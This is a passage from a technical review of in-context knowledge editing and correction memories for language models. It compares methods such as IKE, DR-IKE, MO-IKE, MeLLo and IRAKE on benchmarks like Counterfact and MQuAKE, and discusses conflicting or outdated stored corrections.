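| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| OPT-175B, unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| OPT-175B, fact alone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
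| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

With only the fact in its prompt, GPT-J applied it too widely. It favoured the new answer on almost every edited prompt, but also on most prompts outside the scope. Adding the 32 demonstrations roughly doubled its specificity, bringing it close to ROME's. On Meta's OPT-175B, which is about thirty times the size of GPT-J, the demonstrations raised specificity to within two points of the unedited model. Zheng and colleagues did not run ROME on OPT-175B because they considered that it would take too many resources at that size.

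Removing the retain demonstrations from the prompt lowered GPT-J's specificity to 11.5, below its score with no demonstrations at all. This is probably because every remaining demonstration ended with the new answer, which taught the model always to give it. Removing the update demonstrations lowered generalisation from 95.2 to 73.8, while removing the copy demonstrations changed little.

Choosing demonstrations at random instead of by similarity left generalisation unchanged but lowered specificity from 77.0 to 45.0. GPT-J apparently needed demonstrations with similar facts to distinguish what an edit should change from what it should leave alone. With only four demonstrations, generalisation was 83.5, below the 91.0 that GPT-J reached when given the new fact without any demonstrations.

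Real corrections are rarely one-line statements. In 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-line fact with a longer Wikipedia passage, altered to contain the new answer. IKE then scored 75 on prompts about the edited fact, meaning the edit failed in a quarter of the cases, and 73 on out-of-scope prompts. The passage without demonstrations scored 65 and 64. The demonstrations still helped, but less than they did with one-line facts.

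### What the scores compare

These scores don't measure what the model would write. For an edited or rephrased prompt, an edit succeeds if

P(new answer) > P(old answer)

and for an out-of-scope prompt it succeeds if the inequality is reversed. Counterfact contains the unfinished sentence "Danielle Darrieux, a native". Suppose a model gives "of" a probability of 60%, "English" 4% and "French" 3%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would probably write "of Paris". To produce the right text, the new answer has to beat every possible continuation, not just the old answer. SERAC's test was stricter in this respect, which may explain part of the difference between GPT-J's 99.7 with the bare fact and the 0.487 of the retrieve-and-prompt baseline.

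Zheng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities. On rephrased prompts, GPT-J with the fact alone gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 91.0% of the time, but the new answer's average lead was only 33 percentage points, compared with 65 for IKE and 78 for ROME. IKE's demonstrations therefore made the new answer much more probable, although they raised the success rate by only four points.

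The specificity score is lenient too, because a model can switch to a third answer and still pass. Any such change would fail the locality measure that Yao and colleagues use. However, a perfect specificity score is unrealistic, because even unedited GPT-J sometimes assigns the wrong answer a higher probability, and it scored only 83.2. IKE's 77.0 should therefore be compared with that score, which is about six points higher.

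On out-of-scope prompts, IKE also increased the old answer's average lead from 7 points in the unedited model to 35. This makes right answers more likely, perhaps because the demonstrations show GPT-J what kind of word should come next. Strictly speaking, though, it departs from IKE's second aim of leaving these probabilities unchanged.

### Learning which demonstrations to include

IKE uses the same number and mix of demonstrations for every edit. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that too many retain demonstrations can push a model back to its old answer. Their method, DR-IKE, keeps the copy and update demonstrations fixed and learns which retain demonstrations to add.

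DR-IKE trains by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its choices bring. A small network scores the candidate demonstrations and converts the scores into probabilities. The system adds a candidate to the prompt, queries the frozen model and receives a reward r of +1 if the model gives the new answer, or −1 if it doesn't. It then adds another candidate and repeats the process. Training minimises

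L(θ) = −Σ rₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the demonstration added at step t, sₜ is the question with the demonstrations chosen so far, and π_θ is the probability the network gave to that choice. The network thus learns to favour demonstrations that were followed by the new answer.

The system includes a candidate demonstration only if its probability exceeds a threshold. When an added demonstration turns a right answer into a wrong one, the system raises the threshold to the highest probability among the unused candidates, which shortens later prompts. The method needs only the frozen model's text output, so it works through an API.

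On 100 Counterfact edits with Llama 3.1 8B, DR-IKE raised success on the edited prompts from IKE's 76% to 89%, and on rephrasings from 67% to 81%. But the share of out-of-scope answers that stayed right fell from 76% to 66%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Nafee and colleagues accessed through its API, edit success rose from 69% to 91%, while that share fell from 57% to 46%. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that the method preserves accuracy on unrelated queries. The loss isn't surprising, since the reward depends only on whether the model gives the new answer.

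A simpler variant, which used the learned ranking but always kept the top half of the retain demonstrations, avoided this loss. With Llama 3.1 8B it scored 86% on edited prompts, 71% on rephrasings and 78% on out-of-scope prompts, at least slightly better than IKE on all three. Using the learned threshold raised the score on edited prompts by another three points and on rephrasings by another ten, but lowered it on out-of-scope prompts by twelve.

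Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward. Their method, MO-IKE, builds a prompt one step at a time, choosing at each step a copy, update or retain demonstration or deciding to stop. The reward for the finished prompt is

r = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

Here R is 1 if the model gives the new answer to the edited question and 0 otherwise. C₁ is 1 if it fails on a rephrasing, C₂ is 1 if it gets a neighbouring question wrong, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. If both weights were 0.5, a prompt that passed every test would get a reward of 1, and one that failed only on the neighbouring question would get 0.5. DR-IKE would have given both prompts the same reward. MO-IKE builds several prompts for each edit and reinforces the choices that produced prompts with rewards above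 the group's average.

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on 300 Counterfact edits. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Out-of-scope prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | IKE | 58.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 |
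| Mistral 7B | DR-IKE | 74.7 | 88.3 | 42.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MO-IKE | 80.1 | 90.7 | 65.0 |

MO-IKE had a higher edit success rate than DR-IKE (91.1% vs. 87.1%) and a higher out-of-scope score (63.4% vs. 41.0%), averaged over five training runs with Llama 3.2 3B. Its success rate on rephrasings was slightly lower (77.7% vs. 79.1%).

The true improvement over DR-IKE may be smaller, because Nafee and colleagues reported an out-of-scope score of 61% for DR-IKE on the same Llama model, much higher than Wang and colleagues obtained when they ran it. The new reward also accounts for only part of the difference in the table. When Wang and colleagues trained MO-IKE without either penalty, it still scored 50.0% on out-of-scope prompts, so about 15 of the 23 points gained over DR-IKE must come from other changes, such as choosing among all three kinds of demonstration.

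Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an out-of-scope score of about 60% is still low and attribute it to the limits of learning from a prompt. On zsRE, MO-IKE kept only 22% of the out-of-scope answers, and IKE kept 19%. However, a retriever trained with Llama worked just as well with Mistral, without retraining.

### Do current models still ignore corrections?

Unlike the models people use now, GPT-J and OPT-175B were not trained to follow instructions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model received a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model had already answered, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. In the last, which used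 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
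| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The models could answer only 40% to 62% of these questions correctly by themselves, so they often had little knowledge for the false sentences to override. But even on the best-known third of the subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.7% of the time when the false sentence came first. When they had already committed to an answer, the rate on these subjects fell to 71.7% for Claude and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, but it stayed at about 95% on the least-known third.

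This favours a memory of corrections, which normally adds the correction before the model has answered. A model is less likely to follow a correction when the user objects straight after a mistake. Quoting the model's earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence hardly affected GPT-5.5, which still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, but the rate dropped to 80.2% for DeepSeek and 70.0% for Llama. For models like DeepSeek and Llama, this is a good reason to store corrections without the old wrong answer, as MemPrompt does.

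Models that reason at length before answering also follow a document when told to. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on 200 questions. The models included DeepSeek R1 and versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off. When told to use only a document that contained a false answer, they gave that answer in 95% to 99% of cases. None gave the correct answer from its training.

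These models' written reasoning was a poor guide to why they chose an answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Its explanations for opposite answers were almost as similar to each other as its explanations for the same answer. For example, Claude listed the same three facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki under both sets of instructions, then partly accepted that he was a politician in one case and rejected it in the other. A developer therefore can't rely on the written reasoning to tell whether a stored correction determined the answer.

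Even when models answer wrongly, they seldom repeat a memorised fact. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of nine models, answered 95.7% of questions correctly from the original texts and 92.3% from the altered ones. Among the wrong answers to reasoning questions about altered texts, 1.0% to 3.2% repeated the real fact, depending on the model. Unfamiliar content seems to make reasoning less reliable in other ways. More reasoning effort did not remove GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gap between original and altered texts, which was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and 4.4 at the highest.

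Accuracy on the altered texts was lowest when they mixed real and invented details. It fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. A correction creates a similar mixture, because it changes one fact and leaves the related ones as the model learned them.

Models still ignore some corrections, especially implausible ones. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that agreed with their training, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage claimed that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Although told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with the absurd passages than with those that matched its training. Few users will enter corrections this absurd, but a true correction about a surprising recent event could be just as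 implausible given the model's training.

Step-by-step reasoning may make this worse. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model that had false facts trained into its weights, such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. While reasoning, it recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and returned to what it had learned before. This may not happen when the correction is in the prompt instead. Corrections in the prompt do fail more often when the model must work out a consequence. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had to combine a contradictory premise with their own knowledge.

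### How placement and wording affect the result

*The Culture Within* (2026) tested three models with statements about a country's customs that contradicted what the models had learned. The models resisted the statement in only 5.0% to 7.5% of answers when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. Moving a plain statement from after the description of the country to before it raised resistance by 21 to 33 percentage points. The statement was most effective as the last piece of evidence. MemPrompt puts the clarification after the question, which fits this pattern.

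Repetition can also help. When Sun and colleagues repeated a contradictory passage several times, models followed it more often on questions about the passage. This worked about as well as adding an explanation of the contradiction, and it interfered less with questions the models should have answered from their own knowledge. But when a prompt contained two conflicting passages and the models still made errors, they tended to favour the repeated passage. A store with several copies of an outdated correction could therefore give it undue influence.

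Examples in the prompt still help some current models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that 16 examples substantially improved counting when the right answer conflicted with general knowledge. Turning on a reasoning mode did not consistently improve results further.

### Do models apply corrections too readily?

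The low rates in the last column of Jeripity Venkata's table show that GPT-5.5 and Claude can disregard a sentence when told to. A memory system can't routinely include that instruction, because the corrections it adds are meant to be followed. Without the instruction, these models accepted a randomly chosen wrong answer almost every time, so they would probably accept a user's mistaken correction just as readily.

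Instructions are also less effective against plausible text. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% with an absurd passage. These results look much worse than GPT-5.5's, but the passages were harder to reject. They came from datasets whose questions have more than one acceptable answer, so following the passage didn't always produce a false answer.

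In the closest test to a user's clarification, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine models that a familiar Mandarin noun had a new meaning, for example that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", and asked them to translate sentences containing it. The models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations. The rate was 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning, for instance by mentioning ripeness, and 64% when it suited the old one.

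Using the new meaning in a sentence about employment is clearly a mistake when the prompt includes an instruction to ignore newly created rules. Without that instruction, it isn't necessarily a mistake, since the prompt may have described a variety of Mandarin that uses the word that way. With the instruction, the models still used the new meaning 60% of the time, and seven of the nine used it in more than half of their translations. The definition came after the instruction, which may have strengthened the definition's effect.

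Larger models used the supplied meaning more often than smaller ones from the same family, so greater capability did not make them more selective. Reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at ignoring the supplied meaning when told to, but led two Qwen models to use it almost everywhere.

Most of these experiments test whether a model accepts a statement about the question it has been asked, not whether it ignores the statement when it doesn't apply. Yamin and colleagues did include some plainly irrelevant premises, such as one about fatty food before a question about rain and flooding, and GPT-5 almost always ignored them. Questions that closely resemble the edited one are harder. On Counterfact, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept only 46% to 57% of its answers to out-of-scope questions, though it is an older model and its prompts contained many demonstrations. None of these studies tested GPT-5.5 or a later model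 on the same out-of-scope questions.

When a leading model receives a short, plausible correction before it answers, the greater risk now seems to be that it will apply the correction where it doesn't belong. Such a model ignores the correction in only 1–2% of cases, so it will usually also follow one that the search retrieved by mistake, or a stored preference that doesn't suit the new task. Ignored corrections are still a substantial problem with some open models, when the correction is implausible, and when it arrives after the model has answered.

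Wording a correction tentatively can make the model more selective about when it applies the correction. When Wu and colleagues changed "means" to "may mean", use of the new meaning fell from 64% to 39% in sentences that suited the old meaning, but only from 86% to 75% in sentences that suited the new one. A system could use tentative wording when it is unsure that a correction applies to the question, and plain wording when the correction clearly applies.

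## Does a corrected fact change the answers that depend on it?

Suppose a memory holds the correction "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada". It is false, like many corrections in these tests. A user then asks for the capital of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse. Without the correction, the answer depends on three facts:

- Ivanka Trump's spouse is Jared Kushner.
- Jared Kushner is a citizen of the United States.
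- The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C.

The correction changes Kushner's citizenship to Canadian, so the right answer is now Ottawa, the capital of Canada. But the question mentions neither Kushner nor Canada. A search that compares the question with the stored corrections could easily return "The capital of United States is Seattle" instead, because both contain the word "capital".

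Researchers call this a multi-hop question, with one hop for each fact. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, (s, r, o), and a chain of facts as

(s₁, r₁, o₁), (s₂, r₂, o₂), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ), where oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁

Each fact's object is the subject of the next fact, so changing one object can change everything after it. The question names only the first subject, s₁, but the correction may be about any later one.

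### Splitting the question

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the test *MQuAKE* from such chains, each with two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database. ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question about each chain. In the counterfactual part, the researchers replaced one to four facts per chain with false ones. One example makes James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and the answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is, to Beijing. The Glasgow edit matters only after the model has applied the Watt edit, so nothing in the original question could lead a search to it. The other part uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new British prime minister.

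Weight editing did badly on these questions. MEMIT, a method designed for large numbers of edits, changed GPT-J's weights so that the model could state 96.2% of the edited facts. But the edited model answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, or 11.8% when prompted to reason step by step. Before the edits, GPT-J had answered about 40% correctly.

Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which keeps the model frozen and stores the edits as sentences. Like SERAC, it searches an external list, but it trains no extra networks and can use several edits for one question. It answers the question about Ivanka Trump's spouse as follows:

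1. The model writes a subquestion, "Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse?", and drafts an answer from its own knowledge, Jared Kushner.
2. The retriever returns the stored edit closest to the subquestion, which says that David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron.
3. The model checks whether this edit contradicts the draft. It doesn't, so the model keeps "Jared Kushner".
4. The model asks for Kushner's country of citizenship and drafts "United States". This time the retriever returns "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", which contradicts the draft, so the model changes its answer to Canada.
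5. The model asks for the capital of Canada and drafts "Ottawa". The closest edit concerns the capital of the United States, so the model keeps its draft and gives Ottawa as the final answer.

The search finds the correction in step 4 because the subquestion names Kushner. MeLLo has no similarity threshold, so it retrieves one correction for every subquestion and relies on the model to reject any that don't apply.

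### Accuracy as the edits accumulate

Zhong and colleagues tested how a larger memory affects MeLLo by storing the edits for many questions together. The column headings below give the number of questions whose edits share the memory ("edited instances"). The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Counterfactual edits | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
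| GPT-J, MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

| Real changes | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, MeLLo | 85.9 | 45.7 | 33.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 91.1 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.5 |

MeLLo was more accurate than MEMIT for every number of edited instances, but on counterfactual edits it lost much of its accuracy as that number rose from one to 100. With GPT-3.5, it retrieved every necessary edit for 88.1% of instances when one was edited at a time and 59.7% when 3,000 were edited together. Accuracy was far below these percentages in both cases, so GPT-3.5 must also have made mistakes after finding the right edits.

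The real changes were easier. Each question depended on a single edit, and all the edits concerned who held a position, such as head of state. GPT-J's accuracy still fell from 85.9% to 30.7% as the memory grew, although it used the same retriever as GPT-3.5. A larger memory nearly always contains an edit that resembles the subquestion, and GPT-J was probably worse than GPT-3.5 at rejecting edits that didn't apply.

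All these scores overstate how often a user would get a right answer, because an instance counts as correct if the model answers any of its three versions correctly, while a user asks only one. A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to be right.

The original set of 3,000 counterfactual instances also contained an error. Edits for one question could change the right answer to another, which made some reference answers wrong when the memory held every instance's edits, but not when it held only one instance's. *DeepEdit* (2024) counted 998 affected instances. Zhong and colleagues replaced the set in September 2024, and the scores above come from the corrected version. Older papers that tested on "MQuAKE-CF-3K" with all the edits in memory may have marked some right answers as wrong.

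### Other consequences of a changed fact

MeLLo's scores reflect errors in both the search and the model's reasoning. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, removed the search by testing one edit at a time. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers more kinds of consequence than MQuAKE. The abstract gives its size as 5,000 edits, but the counts in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones.

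Cohen and colleagues compared weight editing with a simple baseline that puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". Unlike IKE, this baseline uses no demonstrations. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, averaged over the three groups of edits. The examples all follow from one edit, which gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of consequence | Example of what the model should know | ROME (weight editing) | Fact in prompt |
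|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 31.0 | 62.6 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 40.2 | 77.9 |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sibling called Carminowe | 38.6 | 77.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 96.5 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 71.8 | 99.8 |
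| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 39.6 | 75.2 |
| **Average** | | **53.0** | **82.2** |

The baseline also beat ROME on two of the three groups with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and came within two points of it on the third. On GPT-3, where weight editing was impossible, the baseline's average scores on the three groups ranged from 77.7% to 90.3%.

The two methods were not scored on exactly the same questions, because Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had taken effect and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. But the gap on LLaMA is wide and consistent with MEMIT's failure on MQuAKE. Weight editing can teach a model to repeat a new fact without changing its answers about related facts.

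Putting the corrected fact in the prompt did not completely solve the problem. In a sample of 200 of LLaMA's failures with the baseline, the model gave its old answer in only 11% and declined to answer in 71%, for instance by writing "unknown". GPT-3 also declined to answer about half of a sample of questions on logical generalisation, where it scored as low as 31%. After a correction, a model may therefore stop giving its old answer but become less likely to state what follows from the new fact.

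Newer models have given mixed results. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* reports that Qwen3, given the relevant facts in an "oracle" prompt, scored about 90% on MQuAKE questions that depended on an edit. That is far better than GPT-3.5 with MeLLo, which had to find the edits itself. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 did poorly in Yamin and colleagues' tests of this kind of reasoning.

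### When the model's subquestions miss the edit

Even when memory held only one instance, and so at most four edits, MeLLo's retrieval missed at least one necessary edit 12% of the time, which a crowded memory can't explain. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely cause called edit skipping, where the model splits the question into subquestions, none of which is about the edited fact.

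The steps can be too large. Suppose the memory has a new entry for the president of the United States, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. If the model's first subquestion is "Who is the First Lady?", it can answer from its weights without a subquestion about the president. The steps can also be too small. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the stored edit places Los Angeles in Asia, but the model's subquestion is which state Los Angeles is in. The edit doesn't answer that, so the model continues from the state and never uses the edit.

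Their system, IRAKE, searches the memory before it splits the question. It retrieves the three edits closest to the whole question and has the model choose the one most useful for the next step, or none. The model then receives the chosen edit phrased as a question, such as which continent a city is in, and uses it to write its own subquestion. A second, more precise search uses the subquestion to find the answer. IRAKE then rewrites the original question to include that answer and repeats the process. Without this rewriting, later edits would be missed for the same reason as the one about Kushner.

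IRAKE also retrieves a similar question it has already solved and uses the way it split that question as an example. If it reaches a final answer without finding another edit, it returns to an earlier point and splits the question without guidance.

Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE on 2,002 MQuAKE instances that excluded the conflicting edits. Each cell in the table gives final-answer accuracy, then hop-wise accuracy, with all the edits in memory. PokeMQA, the strongest of the earlier methods in this comparison, uses a separate classifier to judge whether an edit applies.

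| Model | MeLLo | PokeMQA | IRAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3 / 7.3 | 36.8 / 25.0 | 55.2 / 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.9 / 22.3 | 44.8 / 33.8 | 50.5 / 38.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.2 / 5.4 | 34.7 / 23.8 | 46.8 / 42.1 |

Most of the gain came from the guidance by edits. Removing it lowered Llama's accuracy from 55.2% to 42.1%, while removing the solved examples lowered it only to 51.6%. The solved examples came from a training set of 9,218 instances, the same number as in the full counterfactual part of MQuAKE, so they may have included some of the test questions. IRAKE's lead over PokeMQA doesn't depend on the solved examples, however.

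IRAKE takes 14.6 seconds per question, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA, and uses about three times as many input tokens at each step.

Liu and colleagues guide the model with a question because showing it the edit can produce expressions of doubt in its output. When they showed Llama the full edited fact instead, accuracy was five points lower. GPT-4o mini selected more of the necessary edits than Llama did but answered fewer questions correctly, and its output contained more expressions of doubt. For example, after an edit that made Angri the capital of the United Kingdom, a model could generate a question about whether that was correct instead of moving on to the next step. True corrections should usually cause less doubt than false edits like this one.

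### The best recent results, and what still fails

*HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent scores on MQuAKE. With Qwen3-8B and all the edits in memory, its system correctly answered 76.2% of the questions about counterfactual edits and 96.8% of those about real changes. MeLLo scored 43.3% and 83.7% with the same model. HyperPatch's hop-wise accuracy was nearly as high as its answer accuracy, at 71.4% and 93.6%, so few of its right answers came from wrong steps.

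HyperPatch, however, stores existing facts in its memory as well as edits. When an edit arrives, it either replaces an old fact or adds a new one. The model can therefore look up links in the chain that nobody has edited, whereas MeLLo and IRAKE rely on the model's own knowledge for those links. This helps if an organisation already has a database of facts, but a memory that contains only users' corrections can't supply the unedited links.

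Deciding which facts to replace is also difficult. When Chan and colleagues removed the rule for this decision, accuracy with GPT-4o mini fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, because the system overwrote facts it should have kept.

Without such a database, accuracy still drops sharply as edits accumulate. In *MIRAGE*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks each intermediate answer and tries to repair the wrong ones. With GPT-4o, it scored 78.3% on counterfactual questions with one edited instance in memory and 42.3% with all of them. On MQuAKE-Remastered, a repaired version of the benchmark, its score fell from 54.8% to 24.0% with only 100 instances. The most common structural error in the reasoning was answering immediately, without splitting the question. In other cases, the model failed to write the next subquestion or kept retrieving the same answer for different subquestions.

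Putting every fact in the prompt avoids the search, but models then have trouble following the chain through a long list. MemoryAgentBench, the benchmark in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), includes a test made from MQuAKE's edits, with numbered lists of facts in which later statements override earlier ones. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole list with each question. The model answered 90% of the questions that needed one fact and 60% of those that needed several.

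Some of the apparent failures were errors in the test. In one list, a late statement makes Grosseto the capital of India, but the reference answer to a question that depends on it is still New Delhi. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 60 such errors among the 400 multi-hop questions. These errors don't explain all the failures, though. On the longest list, with 18,332 statements, Gemini solved only 4 of the 36 multi-hop questions that a simple program could answer by always keeping the newest statement.

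Memory systems that search these lists have the same difficulty. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that six of them scored between 28% and 37% on multi-hop questions with the shortest list, and between 17% and 19% with a list about five times as long. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), GPT-4o mini was asked to identify, in a single step, both groups of facts that a question needed, and it succeeded in only 34 of 100 cases. Most of its failures came from treating two different relations as one.

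None of these studies tested a leading model from late 2026, which would probably split questions into subquestions and follow long chains more reliably. It would not necessarily retrieve more of the edits, because IRAKE's results show that retrieval also depends on how well the subquestions match what the memory contains.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program suggests another approach, letting ordinary software keep track of the facts. Without using a language model, it answered 66.5% of the multi-hop questions, more than Gemini did. But it could read the lists only because nearly every statement followed one of 35 fixed sentence patterns. Users' corrections seldom follow such patterns, so a language model would first have to turn each one into a subject, a relation and an object without changing what the user meant.

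## What happens when the memory grows and many people write to it?

Most of the experiments so far used a single simulated user, whose corrections the system could safely accept. A service that collects corrections from thousands of people over several years can't safely accept them all. Its memory will contain contradictions, outdated facts, passing remarks, mistakes and private information, and perhaps text that an attacker planted.

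### When two users mean different things

A songwriter who asks "What is like fast?" may want a rhyme, while a student who asks the same question wants a synonym. If they share a memory, the system is likely to retrieve the songwriter's clarification, "I wanted a rhyme", when the student asks "What is like pretty?" Both people are right about what they meant. Better search can't fix this, because the question's text doesn't show who asked it.

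The simplest remedy is to give every user a separate memory. Each row then records the user as well as the question and clarification, and the system searches only the rows of the person asking. But users then don't benefit from each other's corrections, so each of them would have to go through the roughly thirty failures that MemPrompt needs to cover its fifteen question wordings.

A system can also share facts among users, such as what a penny is made of, and keep each user's preferences and personal meanings separate. But users disagree about facts too, so the system needs a rule for whose correction to accept. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a test of one such rule, based on authority. A model receives conflicting instructions from several people and must use each person's role to list which to accept and which to refuse. Such a rule could work in a company, where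 a manager's correction can outrank a trainee's, but strangers using a public service have no such ranking.

### When a new correction contradicts an old one

Even a single user's entries go out of date. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, gives the example of a memory that first stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user then asks which team Sagan plays for now. Both sentences name Sagan and neither is much closer to the question, so the retriever returns both, in an order that depends on small accidents of wording. The system can deal with this in several ways:

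- It can sort the retrieved sentences by date, so that TotalEnergies comes first. The model still receives both sentences, and nothing in them shows which is current.
- It can print the date beside each sentence and leave the model to choose.
- It can replace the old sentence when the new one arrives. The retriever then has only TotalEnergies to return, but the system must first recognise that the two sentences are versions of one fact.
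- It can mark the old sentence as invalid and keep it, which makes a mistaken replacement reversible.

Murshed tested these options on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams and employers. Two models answered a question about each fact using the top five retrieved sentences. The figures are percentages, and the last four columns show how often each model was right.

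| Treatment of old versions | Current version ranked first | Both versions in top five | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 95.9 | 61.1 | 95.7 |
| Keep all, newest first | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 94.4 |
| Replace, matching by similarity | 85.9 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 91.5 |
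| Replace, matching by exact name | 97.2 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.0 |

Putting the newest sentence first doubled the share of questions for which the search ranked the current version highest, but it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 22.9 points. When Murshed reversed the order of the sentences in the prompt, so that the newest came last, sorting by date raised accuracy by 13.9 points instead. The model apparently gave more weight to whatever came last. Showing the dates removed most of the problem for both models and added only a few tokens to the prompt.

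Dates help only if the newest statement is correct, as it always was in this test. In a memory of corrections, the newest entry may be a user's mistake. Murshed also left out retractions, in which a user says an earlier statement was wrong.

A model may also repeat an outdated entry even when it's told which entries are newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used the part of MemoryAgentBench in which later statements override earlier ones. They gave two models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and every error repeated the outdated answer.

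In this test, the outdated answers often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, the old statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update falsely named Thomas Kyd. Murshed's updates were true, which may be why dates worked so much better there. A correction that contradicts what the model learned in training will be closer to the Figaro case, so removing the old entry from the search is safer than relying on the model to choose between the two.

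### Replacing, merging and deleting entries

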